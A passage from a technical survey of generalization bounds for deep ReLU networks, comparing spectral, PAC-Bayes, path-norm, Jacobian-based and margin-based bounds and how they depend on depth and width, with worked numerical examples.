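again without constants and logarithms. This choice of σ depends on the trained weights, which P may not do, so Neyshabur and colleagues prove the bound for a whole grid of values at once.

### Which of the two is smaller?

The two bounds share the factor CS/(γ√n) but measure the layers differently. The sum of the row lengths of a matrix is at most √w times its Frobenius norm, with equality when all rows have the same length. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues is therefore never larger than the other, and the two are equal if all units in a layer have weights of equal norm and all layers are alike.

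The difference can be large when few units are active. Suppose the rank-10 matrices of the example network had only ten non-zero rows, each of length 1. The row lengths would sum to 10, while √w times the Frobenius norm would be about 101. The covering bound would require about 100 times fewer examples than the PAC-Bayes bound. In the first version of their paper, Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of all entries, which can be √w times larger than the sum of row lengths. For dense matrices, the PAC-Bayes bound was better than that version's bound.

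The PAC-Bayes proof is shorter, and other researchers have found it easier to modify. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) object that the proof puts equal noise into all weights, although a trained network is much more sensitive to some than to others. They also object that its estimate of the noise's spectral norm can be loose. They instead fit the noise to each weight's sensitivity, which recovers several earlier bounds as special cases and gives some tighter ones.

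### Why depth still costs L^(3/2)

Golowich and colleagues point out that even if every spectral norm is 1, so that their product has no effect, both bounds still grow at least like L^(3/2). When the reference matrices are zero, each ratio a_j/s_j is at least the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, which is at least 1. The correction is therefore at least L^(3/2) in the covering bound and L^(3/2)·√w in the PAC-Bayes bound. With CS/γ equal to 1 and 50,000 examples, even in this best case the covering bound becomes vacuous at about 37 layers, and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes vacuous at 4 layers when the width is 1,024.

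The power of L has the same origin in both proofs. Both fix the permitted change in the output and divide it among the L layers, which leaves about 1/L of it for each. The logarithm of the covering number and the KL divergence both vary with the inverse square of the permitted error, so each layer's contribution grows by a factor of L². Summing over L layers gives L³, and the bounds take the square root, which gives L^(3/2). This calculation allows for the worst case, in which the errors of all layers change the output in the same direction. It is certainly too pessimistic for networks with a single unit per layer, where all the ratios are 1 and extra layers add no capacity.

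Golowich and colleagues also convert the covering bound into one that does not depend on L, provided the relevant norms and their products stay bounded. With a limit on the Frobenius norms, this bound shrinks only as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many examples. For transformers, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) reduces the factor L^(3/2) to √L under limits on the spectral norms, with or without limits on the ranks.

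To apply the two bounds to the example network, we assume that all the rows of each matrix have the same length. Each squared Frobenius norm is 10, so the row lengths sum to √(1,024 × 10), or about 101, and both bounds require about L³ × 1,024 × 10 examples. The table ignores constants and logarithms, as before.

| Bound | Examples required | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter counting | L²w² | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
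| Golowich and colleagues | L · 10^L | 5 × 10⁵ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Both spectral bounds | L³ · w · 10 | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁷ |
| The same, spectral norms 1.5 | 1.5^(2L) · L³ · w · 10 | 7.4 × 10⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |

The spectral bounds require more examples than the bound of Golowich and colleagues up to depth 5, but about 10,000 times fewer at depth 10. They also require fewer examples than parameter counting, by a factor of 20 at depth 5 and 10 at depth 10. This advantage keeps shrinking with depth, and beyond about 100 layers parameter counting would require fewer examples.

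The last row shows how much the requirement depends on the spectral norms being 1. If each norm rises to 1.5 while the margin stays at 1, the requirement grows 58-fold at depth 5 and 3,300-fold at depth 10, and parameter counting is better at both depths. At depth 10, the spectral bounds beat parameter counting only if the norms stay below about 1.12. Nong and Ledent likewise object that the product of the norms blows up as soon as every norm slightly exceeds 1. Later bounds replace part of the product with activations measured on the training data.

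Even when the product of the spectral norms is 1, the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues improves on parameter counting only if the weights have structure. They calculate that, for width w and depth L, the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm must be below about w/L. For a square matrix of random Gaussian entries, this squared ratio is about w/4, so unstructured weights do not meet the condition from depth 4 onwards.

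### Margins on real and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested their bound by comparing its size across training runs. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. The product of the spectral norms closely tracked the generalisation gap, unlike the Euclidean norm of the weights. But the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margins removed this growth, because the margins grew as well.

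The margins alone are no more informative, since their distributions at the end of training looked similar for true and random labels. A margin is meaningful only relative to the norms, so Bartlett and colleagues divided each margin by the bound's complexity term, leaving out its logarithms. After this normalisation, the margins were clearly larger for the true labels.

Normalised margins also rank datasets in a plausible order. They were far larger on MNIST, where many methods reach about 1% test error, than on CIFAR-10. Random labels reduced them to a similar level on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues see this as consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100, but normalised margins don't distinguish CIFAR-100, where a network can beat chance, from random labels,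 where it can't. Weight decay did not visibly increase the normalised margins.

These are correlations, and ordinary training does not control the normalised margin. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) controlled it in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* by fixing the Frobenius norm of every layer during training and using a loss function that pulls every margin towards a chosen target. Their networks learned 1,000 MNIST images with either true or random labels.

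Without the limits on the weights, the network trained on true labels again had the larger normalised margins, and its test accuracy was 81%, against 8.3% for the network trained on random labels. With the limits, and a target margin 100 times larger for the random labels, the network trained on random labels had the larger normalised margins, but the test accuracies were still 81% and 10%. This result does not contradict the theorem, but the bound must have been loose. It has to be at least about 90% for the network trained on random labels, because that was the network's test error, and it is higher still for the network trained on true labels, which had smaller normalised margins but a test error of 19%.

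Farhang and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to have nearly the same Frobenius-normalised margins on the same 500 images, but made one network in each pair fit 1,000 randomly labelled images as well. The paired networks differed significantly in test accuracy. However, when they varied the normalised margin in a standard training setup, the test error closely tracked it. Normalised margins therefore seem to matter among networks trained in similar ways, but they do not determine how well an arbitrary network generalises.

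### Measuring from the initial weights

Training starts from random weights, usually with a standard deviation of about 1/√w. A layer's initial Frobenius norm is then about √w, while its spectral norm is about 2 at any width. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, use the untrained network to show why the growth of the Frobenius norm is a problem for bounds that measure weights from zero. The untrained network's weights do not depend on the data, so its generalisation gap is of order 1/√n at any width, but the product of its layers' squared Frobenius norms grows like w^(L−2).

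If the reference matrices are the initial weights, a_j measures only what training has changed, and the covering bound gives the untrained network a complexity of zero. Measuring from the initial weights helps reduce the bound's dependence on width because trained networks stay close to them. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the Euclidean distance between the initial and final weights. As the width increased, the distance mostly stayed constant or fell, with at most a slight rise at very large widths. It was greater when more of the labels were random, as a measure of complexity should be, but it also grew with the number of training examples.

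In the PAC-Bayes bound, we can centre P on the initial weights, so that the divergence contains the squared distance from them instead of the squared Frobenius norms. Nagarajan and Kolter calculate that this reduces the bound by a factor of √w. At width 1,024 the bound is 32 times smaller, so about 1,000 times fewer examples are needed to reach the same value. The other factor of √w remains because it comes from the spectral norm of the noise, not the size of the weights. The covering bound avoids this factor only if training changes few units, since a change of given Frobenius norm has the largest sum of row lengths when it is spread evenly over all units. Ledent and colleagues make the same point about sparse updates, and add that the bounds are still far from non-vacuous.

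Nagarajan and Kolter could remove the width completely from their bound only for networks without ReLUs. They left open whether a small distance from initialisation guarantees a bound independent of width for ReLU networks, and why training keeps that distance small.

Measuring distance from the initial weights helps less with depth, because the reference matrices do not enter the product S. If the initial spectral norms are about 2, S is about 2^L before training begins. At depth 10, S^2, which determines the number of examples required, is already about a million. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that after training moves the weights a distance r from initialisation, S is at most of order (c(1 + r))^L, where c is independent of the width up to logarithms. If r does not grow with width, neither does this limit on S, but the limit is still exponential in depth.

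## Does measuring the whole function remove the dependence on architecture?

The bounds so far measure each layer separately and multiply the results, so they can be large even when the network computes a simple function. The path norm instead measures the weights along whole paths from input to output. In the resulting theory, adding depth loosens the bound very little, but it also brings very little benefit when inputs are one-dimensional. On trained networks, however, the path norm can be extremely large.

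### Summing over routes

Neyshabur and colleagues introduced the path norm in the same 2015 paper as the bound with the factor 2^L. A route starts at one input coordinate, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. The path norm is the product of the absolute weights along a route, summed over all routes. For a network with a single output,

path norm = |W_L| |W_{L−1}| ⋯ |W₁| **1**,

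where |W| is the matrix of absolute values and **1** is a vector of ones. We can therefore compute it in a single pass through the network, by making all weights positive and setting every input to 1.

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are 2 and 1, and the weights out of them are 1 and −3, so f(x) = φ(2x) − 3φ(x). The products of the absolute weights along the two paths are 2 and 3, so the path norm is 5. The product of the Frobenius norms is √5 · √10, or about 7.1.

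By positive homogeneity, we can multiply the weight into the first hidden unit by 10 and divide the weight out of it by 10. This changes neither the function nor the path norm, but it raises the product of the Frobenius norms to about 60. Scaling a whole layer and reversing this in the next one would have changed neither measure. The product is misleading only when units in the same layer have different scales. In the extreme case, a unit with huge incoming weights and no outgoing ones has no effect on the function and adds nothing to the path norm, but it can make the product as large as we like.

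The path norm also gives a bound. It is never larger than the product, over the layers, of the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit, and Neyshabur and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the two equal. In the example, we scale both hidden units so that their incoming weights are 1. The outgoing weights become 2 and −3, and the product is 1 · 5 = 5. After rescaling a network in this way, we can apply the theorem of Golowich and colleagues for sums of absolute weights, which gives

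Rad ≤ 2√(L + 1 + log d) · (path norm) · C/√n,

where d is the input dimension and C is now the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. The original bound for the path norm had a factor of 2^(L−1) instead of the square root. Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, were the first to put the path norm in place of the product in a bound of the newer kind.

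For the example network of width 1,024, the singular values alone do not determine the path norm. If each matrix has ten 1s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each score depends on at most one route, and the product of the weights along that route is 1. The path norm is then 1 at any depth, and the bound requires only about L examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. But if the weights are spread evenly over each matrix, each layer can multiply the path norm by up to √10, the same factor by which it multiplies the product of the Frobenius norms. The bound can then require up to L · 10^L examples again.

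### The path norm of a trained ResNet

Most networks used in practice contain more than plain layers. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the path norm to networks with skip connections, biases and max pooling. A skip connection carries a layer's output past one or more later layers, which creates shorter paths through the network. A bias acts like a weight from an extra input that is always 1. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs. Such networks may not divide clearly into layers, so the proof removes one unit at a time instead of one layer at a time.

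For networks with ordinary max pooling, their bound on the average generalisation gap is

(4MC/√n) · (path norm) · √( L log(5K) + log(2.5·d·c) ),

where M is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, K is the largest number of inputs to a pooling unit and c is the number of outputs. The bound assumes that C is at least 1, and with biases d counts the extra input.

Gonon and colleagues evaluated this bound for ResNets trained on ImageNet. Apart from M and the path norm, the bound's factors multiply to 0.088 for ResNet-18 and 0.23 for ResNet-152, so 134 more layers increase this part of the bound less than threefold. For the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, M is √2, and the bound would be informative if the path norm were about 10 or less. The path norm of the trained ResNet-18 is 1.3 × 10³⁰. The bound on the gap is therefore about 1.6 × 10²⁹, while the loss on the training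 data is typically between 1 and 2. For ResNet-34 and all the deeper versions, the computation exceeded the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, about 3 × 10³⁸. No choice of margin gave an informative bound on the error rate either.

These numbers arise partly because the path norm adds up all routes as if every unit were active and no routes cancelled. In the four-weight network, the routes contribute 2 and −3 to the slope for positive x, so the slope is −1, but the path norm is 5. A ResNet has far more routes that can cancel or be inactive.

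Gonon and colleagues also pruned ResNet-18 in rounds, removing the smallest weights and then retraining. After 19 rounds, the path norm had fallen to about 10¹⁷. Test accuracy was higher than the full network's for the first 11 rounds, so good accuracy does not require a path norm of 10³⁰. But the bound is still far from informative, even for the pruned networks.

They suggest looking for bounds that use the squares of the route products. The square root of the sum of these squares is only about 250 for ResNet-18, but it is 8.9 × 10¹⁰ for ResNet-152. For networks with more than two layers, such a bound would have to depend on the width, because averaging copies of a unit lowers this measure, just as it lowers the per-unit Euclidean norms.

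### Fixing the norm and leaving the width free

The function φ(2x) − 3φ(x) equals −φ(x), which a single hidden unit can compute with path norm 1, so the path norm of 5 belongs to one particular set of weights. To measure the function itself, we can take the smallest path norm among all networks of a given depth and any width that compute it. The functions whose norm is at most 1 form the unit ball, and the question about architecture becomes which functions are added to the ball as the depth increases.

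E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks*, constructed function spaces of this kind for ReLU networks of infinite width. Nakhleh and Nowak, in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, define the same spaces by a recursion that also works for many other activations. The first ball, B₁, contains the functions w·x + b with w and b within fixed limits. For L ≥ 2, the ball B_L contains all sums

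v₁φ(f₁) + … + v_mφ(f_m), with every f_k in B_{L−1} and |v₁| + … + |v_m| ≤ 1,

for any number m of terms, together with the limits of such sums. The norm of f at depth L is the smallest c for which f/c lies in B_L.

The Rademacher complexity of the ball is at most

2c₀ · √( (L log 2 + log(d + 1)) / n ),

where c₀ depends only on the sizes of the inputs and of the first layer's weights and biases. With 1,024 input coordinates, going from depth 5 to depth 10 raises this bound by about 15%.

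Adding layers also cannot increase the norm of a given function. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so a second ReLU leaves it unchanged. Every function in B₂ is therefore also in B₃, and so on. If a function has norm 5 with one hidden layer, its norm at depth 100 is at most 5.

Measuring the whole function seems to remove nearly all of the dependence on architecture, but only by assuming the best possible weights. Training may find a network whose path norm is much larger than necessary. The value of 10³⁰ for ResNet-18 is only an upper bound on the norm of its function, up to the scaling of the first layer. Finding the norm would require a search over all networks that compute the same function.

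### Depth saturation in one dimension

For a single input x between −1 and 1, with first-layer weights and biases also between −1 and 1, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that

B₂ ⊂ B_L ⊂ 2B₂ at every depth L.

Any number of extra layers can therefore reduce the norm of a function by at most half.

The proof relies on kinks, the points where the slope changes. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit produces at most one kink, and changing the slope by s requires output weights that add up to at least s. The norm at depth 2 is therefore at least the sum of all slope changes, and it exceeds this sum by at most a term that depends on the value and slope at the left end of the interval.

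Applying another ReLU sets the function to zero wherever it is negative, which can create kinks where it crosses zero. Suppose the function falls through zero with slope −3 and later rises through zero with slope 2. Between these points, its slope must change by at least 5 in total. After the ReLU, the slope changes from −3 to 0 and then from 0 to 2, also a total of 5. The total change in slope can grow only if the function is negative at one end of the interval, and then the slope at that end limits the increase.

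Nakhleh and Nowak therefore add terms for the value and slope at both ends to the sum of slope changes. They prove that applying a ReLU never increases this total, and neither does forming the weighted sums in the recursion. The total is at most 2 for functions in B₁, so it is at most 2 at every depth. It is also an upper bound on the norm at depth 2, so the theorem follows, and the constant 2 is the best possible.

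The result also limits functions of many variables, because a deep network restricted to a line is a deep network with one input. If the inputs, first-layer weight vectors and biases all have norm at most 1, then along any line through the origin, the slope changes of a function in B_L add up to at most 2. A function that oscillates rapidly in some direction therefore has a large norm at every depth.

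### The sawtooth, counted in units and in norms

Rapid oscillation is the classic example of what depth can do. In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) used the tent map

T(x) = 2φ(x) − 4φ(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It takes two hidden units. Passing its output through another tent map doubles the number of teeth, so k tent maps in a row give a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) teeth and slopes of ±2^k.

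Composing functions multiplies the number of linear pieces, while widening a single layer only adds pieces. For k = 10, a deep network produces 1,024 pieces with 20 hidden units, but a network with one hidden layer needs 1,024 units. A network with one hidden layer of ten units can produce at most 11 pieces, so by Telgarsky's counting argument it misclassifies at least 31% of 1,024 points on a line with alternating labels.

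Each tent map has one route of weight 2 and one of weight 4, so the path norm of a composition of k tent maps, ignoring biases, is (2 + 4)^k = 6^k. For k = 10, the slope is 1,024 but the path norm is about 60 million. The network with one hidden layer needs a weight of 1,024 for the initial slope and 2,048 for each of the 1,023 kinks, so its path norm is about 2.1 million. The deep network has far fewer units but a path norm 29 times larger. Other deep networks compute the same function with a smaller path norm, but by the saturation theorem no network of any depth can do so with a path norm below about 1.05 million.

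The sawtooth depends on a tent map that amplifies its input. If we divide the tent map by 6, so that its path norm is 1, composing ten of them produces a single tent less than 0.00001 high. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that many known benefits of depth come from amplification that builds up across layers, not from repeated use of the nonlinearity.

Another reason depth does not help here is that the path norm does not fall when units share earlier results. In an older paper, Neyshabur and colleagues prove that every function attains its smallest path norm in a network where no hidden unit feeds more than one other unit. If a unit feeds two later units, we can give each of them its own copy without changing the sum over routes. Copying units in this way gives the ten tent maps 1,024 separate routes and leaves their path norm unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues see the lack of benefit from sharing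 as a shortcoming, since we expect the lower layers of a deep network to compute features that many later units use.

### What a third layer can make learnable

With more than one input coordinate, depth adds new functions. The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has a finite norm at depth 3 but an infinite one at depth 2. Each unit in a depth-2 network, which has one hidden layer, creates a crease along an entire line, but the pyramid's creases end at its corners.

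An extra layer can also determine whether a function can be learned from a realistic amount of data. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) showed that some functions of d variables require a width exponential in d at depth 2 but not at depth 3. We can learn little from such results about very wide networks whose weights are kept small. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) therefore left the width unlimited and measured the sum of the squared weights and biases, which is the quantity weight decay penalises.

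The inputs are pairs of random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions. The target is a sawtooth wave with 3d cycles, applied to √d · (u·v). At depth 3, with about d¹⁵/ε² examples, choosing the network with the smallest sum of squares among those with a training loss of at most ε/4 gives an expected squared error of at most ε, with high probability. At depth 2, the average error stays above 0.0001 unless the number of examples is exponential in d. This holds for every rule that makes the best possible trade-off between training loss and norm, even one that uses the true expected loss to choose among the trade-offs.

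The argument for depth 2 has two parts. First, randomly sampling the units of a network with one hidden layer and a small norm can produce a narrow network that approximates it. Narrow networks of depth 2 cannot approximate the target, so those with small norms cannot either, and approximating the target at depth 2 requires a norm exponential in d. Second, a network of depth 2 can fit n training examples exactly with a norm that grows only slightly faster than n. The learning rule never returns a network with a larger norm than this, so with too few examples it returns a function that fits the data but is far from the target.

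A network of depth 3 avoids the problem by computing the target in two steps. For unit vectors, u·v equals half the sum of (uᵢ + vᵢ)², minus 1. The first hidden layer approximates these squares, and the second computes the sawtooth. The sum of squared weights is then of order d^(5/2). Parkinson and colleagues use the 2015 results of Neyshabur and colleagues to derive a bound on the gap in squared error that grows like the cube of this sum, divided by √n. To keep that bound fixed as d increases, n must grow like d¹⁵.

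Parkinson and colleagues also prove that if depth-2 networks can learn a function from polynomially many examples, so can depth-3 networks, although the guaranteed number is roughly the sixth power of the number for depth 2. They expect both the sixth power and the d¹⁵ to be far from tight. A more serious limitation is that their target function oscillates faster as d grows, which may not be typical of functions that matter in practice. It is not known whether a similar separation exists for functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

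### What the choice of norm decides

Depth saturation applies to functions of one variable, so it does not contradict this result, whose target has 2d variables. Apart from details about biases, the gap between depths 2 and 3 remains if we measure the path norm instead of the sum of squared weights, T. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the path norm is at most (T/L)^(L/2), where L is the depth. At depth 3 the exponent is 3/2, so if T is polynomial in d, the path norm is too. At depth 2, the smallest possible T is twice the smallest path norm, provided that we measure the weights into each hidden unit by their Euclidean length. If the smallest T is exponential in d, the smallest path norm is therefore exponential too.

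The two measures diverge when the depth grows, as it does for the sawtooth. The table compares the two networks for k = 10, ignoring biases. The weights of the network with one hidden layer are scaled to minimise their sum of squares.

| Measure | Ten tent maps, depth 11 | One hidden layer, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 20 | 1,024 |
| Sum of squared weights | 382 | 4.2 million |
| Path norm | 60 million | 2.1 million |
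| Squared product of Frobenius norms | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 4.4 × 10¹² |

The deep network has the smaller sum of squared weights, by a factor of about 11,000. But sums at different depths are not comparable, because a deep network with a small sum can still have a very large product of norms. The last row takes this into account. It determines how many examples the Frobenius bounds require, and the deep network again requires more. Parkinson and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing numbers of examples instead of norms, and they do so only at depths 2 and 3.

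*Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) defines the cost of a function under weight decay as the smallest possible average of the layers' squared Frobenius norms among depth-L networks that compute it. Doubling a function doubles its cost at depth 2 but raises it by only 15% at depth 10. For networks without activations, which compute a single matrix, the cost is the sum of the matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. As L grows, this sum approaches the rank of the matrix, so weight decay in a very deep linear network penalises the number of nonzero singular values but hardly penalises their size.

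This cost is not a norm beyond depth 2, because the average of two functions can have a higher cost than either of them. The maps (x₁, x₂) → (x₁, 0) and (x₁, x₂) → (0, x₂) each have cost 1 at any depth. Their average has two singular values of ½, so its cost is 1 at depth 2 and 1.74 at depth 10. Ongie and Parhi prove that the same can happen at every depth above 2 for ReLU networks with at least two inputs and two outputs. The path norm of a function, by contrast, is a norm at every depth.

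Under both measures, it is unknown whether any function has a finite value with four layers but an infinite value with three. For one-dimensional inputs, Nakhleh and Nowak conjecture that even the set of functions with path norm at most 1 stops growing at depth 3.

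## What does the smoothness of the trained network add?

The path norm of a trained ResNet-18 is very large, partly because it ignores cancellation between paths through the network. A bound can instead use how much the output actually changes when the input or a hidden layer changes. Smoothness here refers to this property of the network, not to the smoothness of the target function or the training loss. Several bounds use it to avoid the product of norms, but most still contain sums over layers and factors of the width.

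### Why the product of spectral norms is too large

The product of the spectral norms equals the Lipschitz constant only if each matrix stretches most in the direction that the previous one stretched. Let W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10). Both have spectral norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100. But the network W₂φ(W₁x) multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and then by 0.1, and the second by 0.1 and then by 10. It therefore computes (φ(x₁), φ(x₂)), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Five such pairs in a row compute the same function, but the product of their norms is 10¹⁰.

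Rescaling the two hidden units would reduce the product to 1 in this example, but it helps less when the stretching directions are not those of individual units. Let W₁ have rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05), and let W₂ be its inverse. Both spectral norms are again 10. Where both hidden units are active, the network returns its input unchanged, and where both are inactive, it returns zero. Where only one is active, the network stretches some input changes by a factor of 50, so its Lipschitz constant is 50. Only about 0.6% of input directions activate exactly one unit, and a training set may contain none of them.

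The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, describes this local behaviour. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which the network stretches a small change to a given input. In the second example that norm is 1 or 0 for nearly all inputs, although the Lipschitz constant is 50 and the product of norms is 100.

### Jacobians on the training data

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) gives an early bound of this kind. If an example has margin γ and the Jacobian's norm is at most J around it, the network makes the same prediction for every input within γ/(2J) of it. Sokolić and colleagues cover the set of possible inputs with balls of half that radius, so the network predicts a single class throughout any ball that contains a training example. The number of examples required is proportional to the number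 of balls and does not depend on depth or width. But if the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface, halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by 2^k, which is about a million for k = 20.

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, avoid this exponential dependence on dimension by covering the layers, as Bartlett and colleagues did. They replace that proof's worst-case limits on the size of each layer's input and on the growth of errors with measurements on the training data. Let A be the largest norm of any input or hidden layer, and J the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian between any two layers, with both counted as 1 if they are smaller. For a network with a smooth activation and no training errors, the error on new data is at most of order

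(1/√n) · [ (J/γ + L³J²) · A · (1 + Σa_j^(2/3))^(3/2) + L²J · (1 + Σb_j^(2/3))^(3/2) ],

ignoring logarithms and a small term. Here a_j is again the sum of the row lengths of W_j, and b_j is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If J, A and the margin stay fixed as layers are added, the bound grows polynomially with depth. It does not contradict the lower bounds that make a product of norms unavoidable, because those apply when only the norms are known.

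J and A depend on the training data, but the covering argument needs a class of functions fixed in advance. Wei and Ma's solution is to change the loss instead of the class. They start with a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, choose a limit for each measured quantity, and define the augmented loss

ℓ_aug = 1 − (1 − ℓ) · I₁ · I₂ ⋯,

with one factor I for each quantity. The factor is 1 while the quantity is within its limit and falls linearly to 0 as the quantity rises to twice the limit. If any quantity is far above its limit, the input therefore counts as a full error. The augmented loss is never smaller than ℓ, and the two agree on the training data if no training example exceeds a limit. Hence

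expected ℓ − training ℓ ≤ expected ℓ_aug − training ℓ_aug,

and a bound for the augmented loss also holds for the original one. The augmented loss is easier to cover because it is constant wherever the network is too sensitive.

The factors cause a further problem because they depend on the hidden layers and might change abruptly. Wei and Ma limit the Jacobian between every pair of layers, because they first tried limiting only the derivative of the loss with respect to each layer and could not control how fast the factors change. To compare two products of Jacobians, they replace one matrix at a time, and the limits control the parts of the product before and after that matrix. At depth 10 there are 190 pairs, if matrices and activations count as separate layers and each layer is also paired with itself. Sums over these pairs and replacements produce the powers of L in the bound.

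On CIFAR-10, Wei and Ma computed a version of the bound's leading term for a 16-layer WideResNet, a residual network with wide layers. The term was far larger when they trained without batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each batch. Adding a penalty on large Jacobians to the training loss reduced test error from 5.98% to 5.46% with a low learning rate, and from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation. These results suggest that the Jacobians matter for generalisation, but not that the bound is close to the measured error.

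### The kink and the all-layer margin

Exchanging Jacobians one at a time works only if each layer's Jacobian changes gradually. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so a tiny change in a hidden layer can change the Jacobian by a fixed amount. One remedy is to require that no unit's input comes too close to zero on the training data, but then the bound contains the inverse of the smallest distance from zero. Nagarajan and Kolter's bound for ReLU networks has the same dependence, and they found these inverses to be large in practice. This is to be expected because four hidden layers of 1,024 units receive about 200 million inputs over 50,000 examples, and some of these will be very close to zero.

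Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid the problem with a different definition of the margin. Let h₀ be the input x, let f_j be the j-th layer, and add a perturbation δ_j after each layer:

h_j = f_j(h_{j−1}) + ‖h_{j−1}‖ · δ_j.

The all-layer margin m is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖²) for which the perturbed network misclassifies x. In a ReLU network, it is enough to perturb the outputs of the weight matrices. Scaling δ_j by ‖h_{j−1}‖ makes the perturbation comparable to a change in the weights, since changing W_j by a matrix of spectral norm ‖δ_j‖ can move the layer's output by up to ‖δ_j‖‖h_{j−1}‖. For a linear two-class classifier and inputs of norm 1, m is the ordinary margin.

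This margin is useful because it changes little when the weights change little. Suppose some perturbations δ_j make a network misclassify x, and take a second network with slightly different weights. If we add to each δ_j the difference between the two networks' layer-j outputs on h_{j−1}, divided by ‖h_{j−1}‖, the second network computes the same hidden vectors as the first and makes the same mistake. The extra perturbation in layer j is no larger than the spectral norm of the difference between the two weight matrices. Unlike an error in layer j in the proof for the ordinary margin, it is not multiplied by the norms of all later layers. The argument never uses a derivative, so it works despite the kink in ReLU.

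For a network with no training errors, the resulting bound on the error is of order

(C₁ + … + C_L)/√n · √(average of 1/m² over the training data),

apart from logarithmic factors. C_j is √w times the Frobenius norm of W_j or the sum of the absolute values of its entries, whichever is smaller. Averaging over the examples makes the bound less sensitive to a few small margins than one based on the worst example. Other versions of the theorem use higher powers of 1/m and shrink faster than 1/√n, at the cost of a stronger dependence on the smallest margins.

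For ReLU networks, the main weakness is that m is hard to compute. A guarantee needs a lower bound on m, but a search that finds a harmful perturbation gives only an upper bound. Wei and Ma derive a lower bound for smooth activations from the Jacobians, the hidden layers and the ordinary margin. For ReLU networks, they can use the product of norms or the distances from the kink, but both give pessimistic bounds.

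The all-layer margin has also led to a training method that perturbs all hidden layers in the direction that increases the loss and then updates the weights. For a 28-layer WideResNet, it reduced the validation error on CIFAR-10 from 3.82% to 3.00%, and from 8.17% to 6.01% when 20% of the labels were random. Dropout, which also perturbs the hidden layers, did not give the same improvement. Each figure is the lowest error during a single run.

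### The average squared gradient

Geometric complexity is much easier to compute. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) define it in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* as the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the input, averaged over the data. For a linear map Ax + b, it is the squared Frobenius norm of A. They argue that many common training techniques, including weight penalties, added noise and the choice of initial weights, keep it small.

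Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, state a bound in terms of this quantity that contains neither depth nor width. They assume that the inputs satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which means that the variance of any function is at most a constant ρ times its average squared gradient. For two classes, the error on new data is supposed to exceed the margin loss by at most

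12√π · (a + √(Gρ/δ)) / (γn) + 3√(log(2/δ)/2n)

for every network with a geometric complexity of at most G and an average output of at most a in absolute value.

The theorem cannot be correct in this form. If the labels are coin flips, a large enough ReLU network can still fit them with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike at each training input, of height +1 or −1 to match the label. A spike of radius r has a slope of about 1/r but occupies a share of the input space proportional to r^d, where d is the input dimension, so it adds only about r^(d−2) to the geometric complexity. If d is at least 3, this vanishes as the spikes narrow. With 50,000 examples, γ = ½ and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error then approaches 2%, although no function can predict coin flips with an error below 50%. The proof fails because it covers the possible outputs on one input at a time, whereas Rademacher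 complexity depends on the outputs on all n inputs together.

Munn and colleagues also ran experiments that do not depend on the theorem, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with true and with random labels. During training, geometric complexity rose and fell with the gap between training and test accuracy, and dividing it by the margin removed its growth. Bartlett and colleagues had found the same pattern for the product of spectral norms in AlexNet. But these experiments follow one architecture over time, so they do not show whether geometric complexity predicts the effect of adding layers.

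### Fitting noise smoothly

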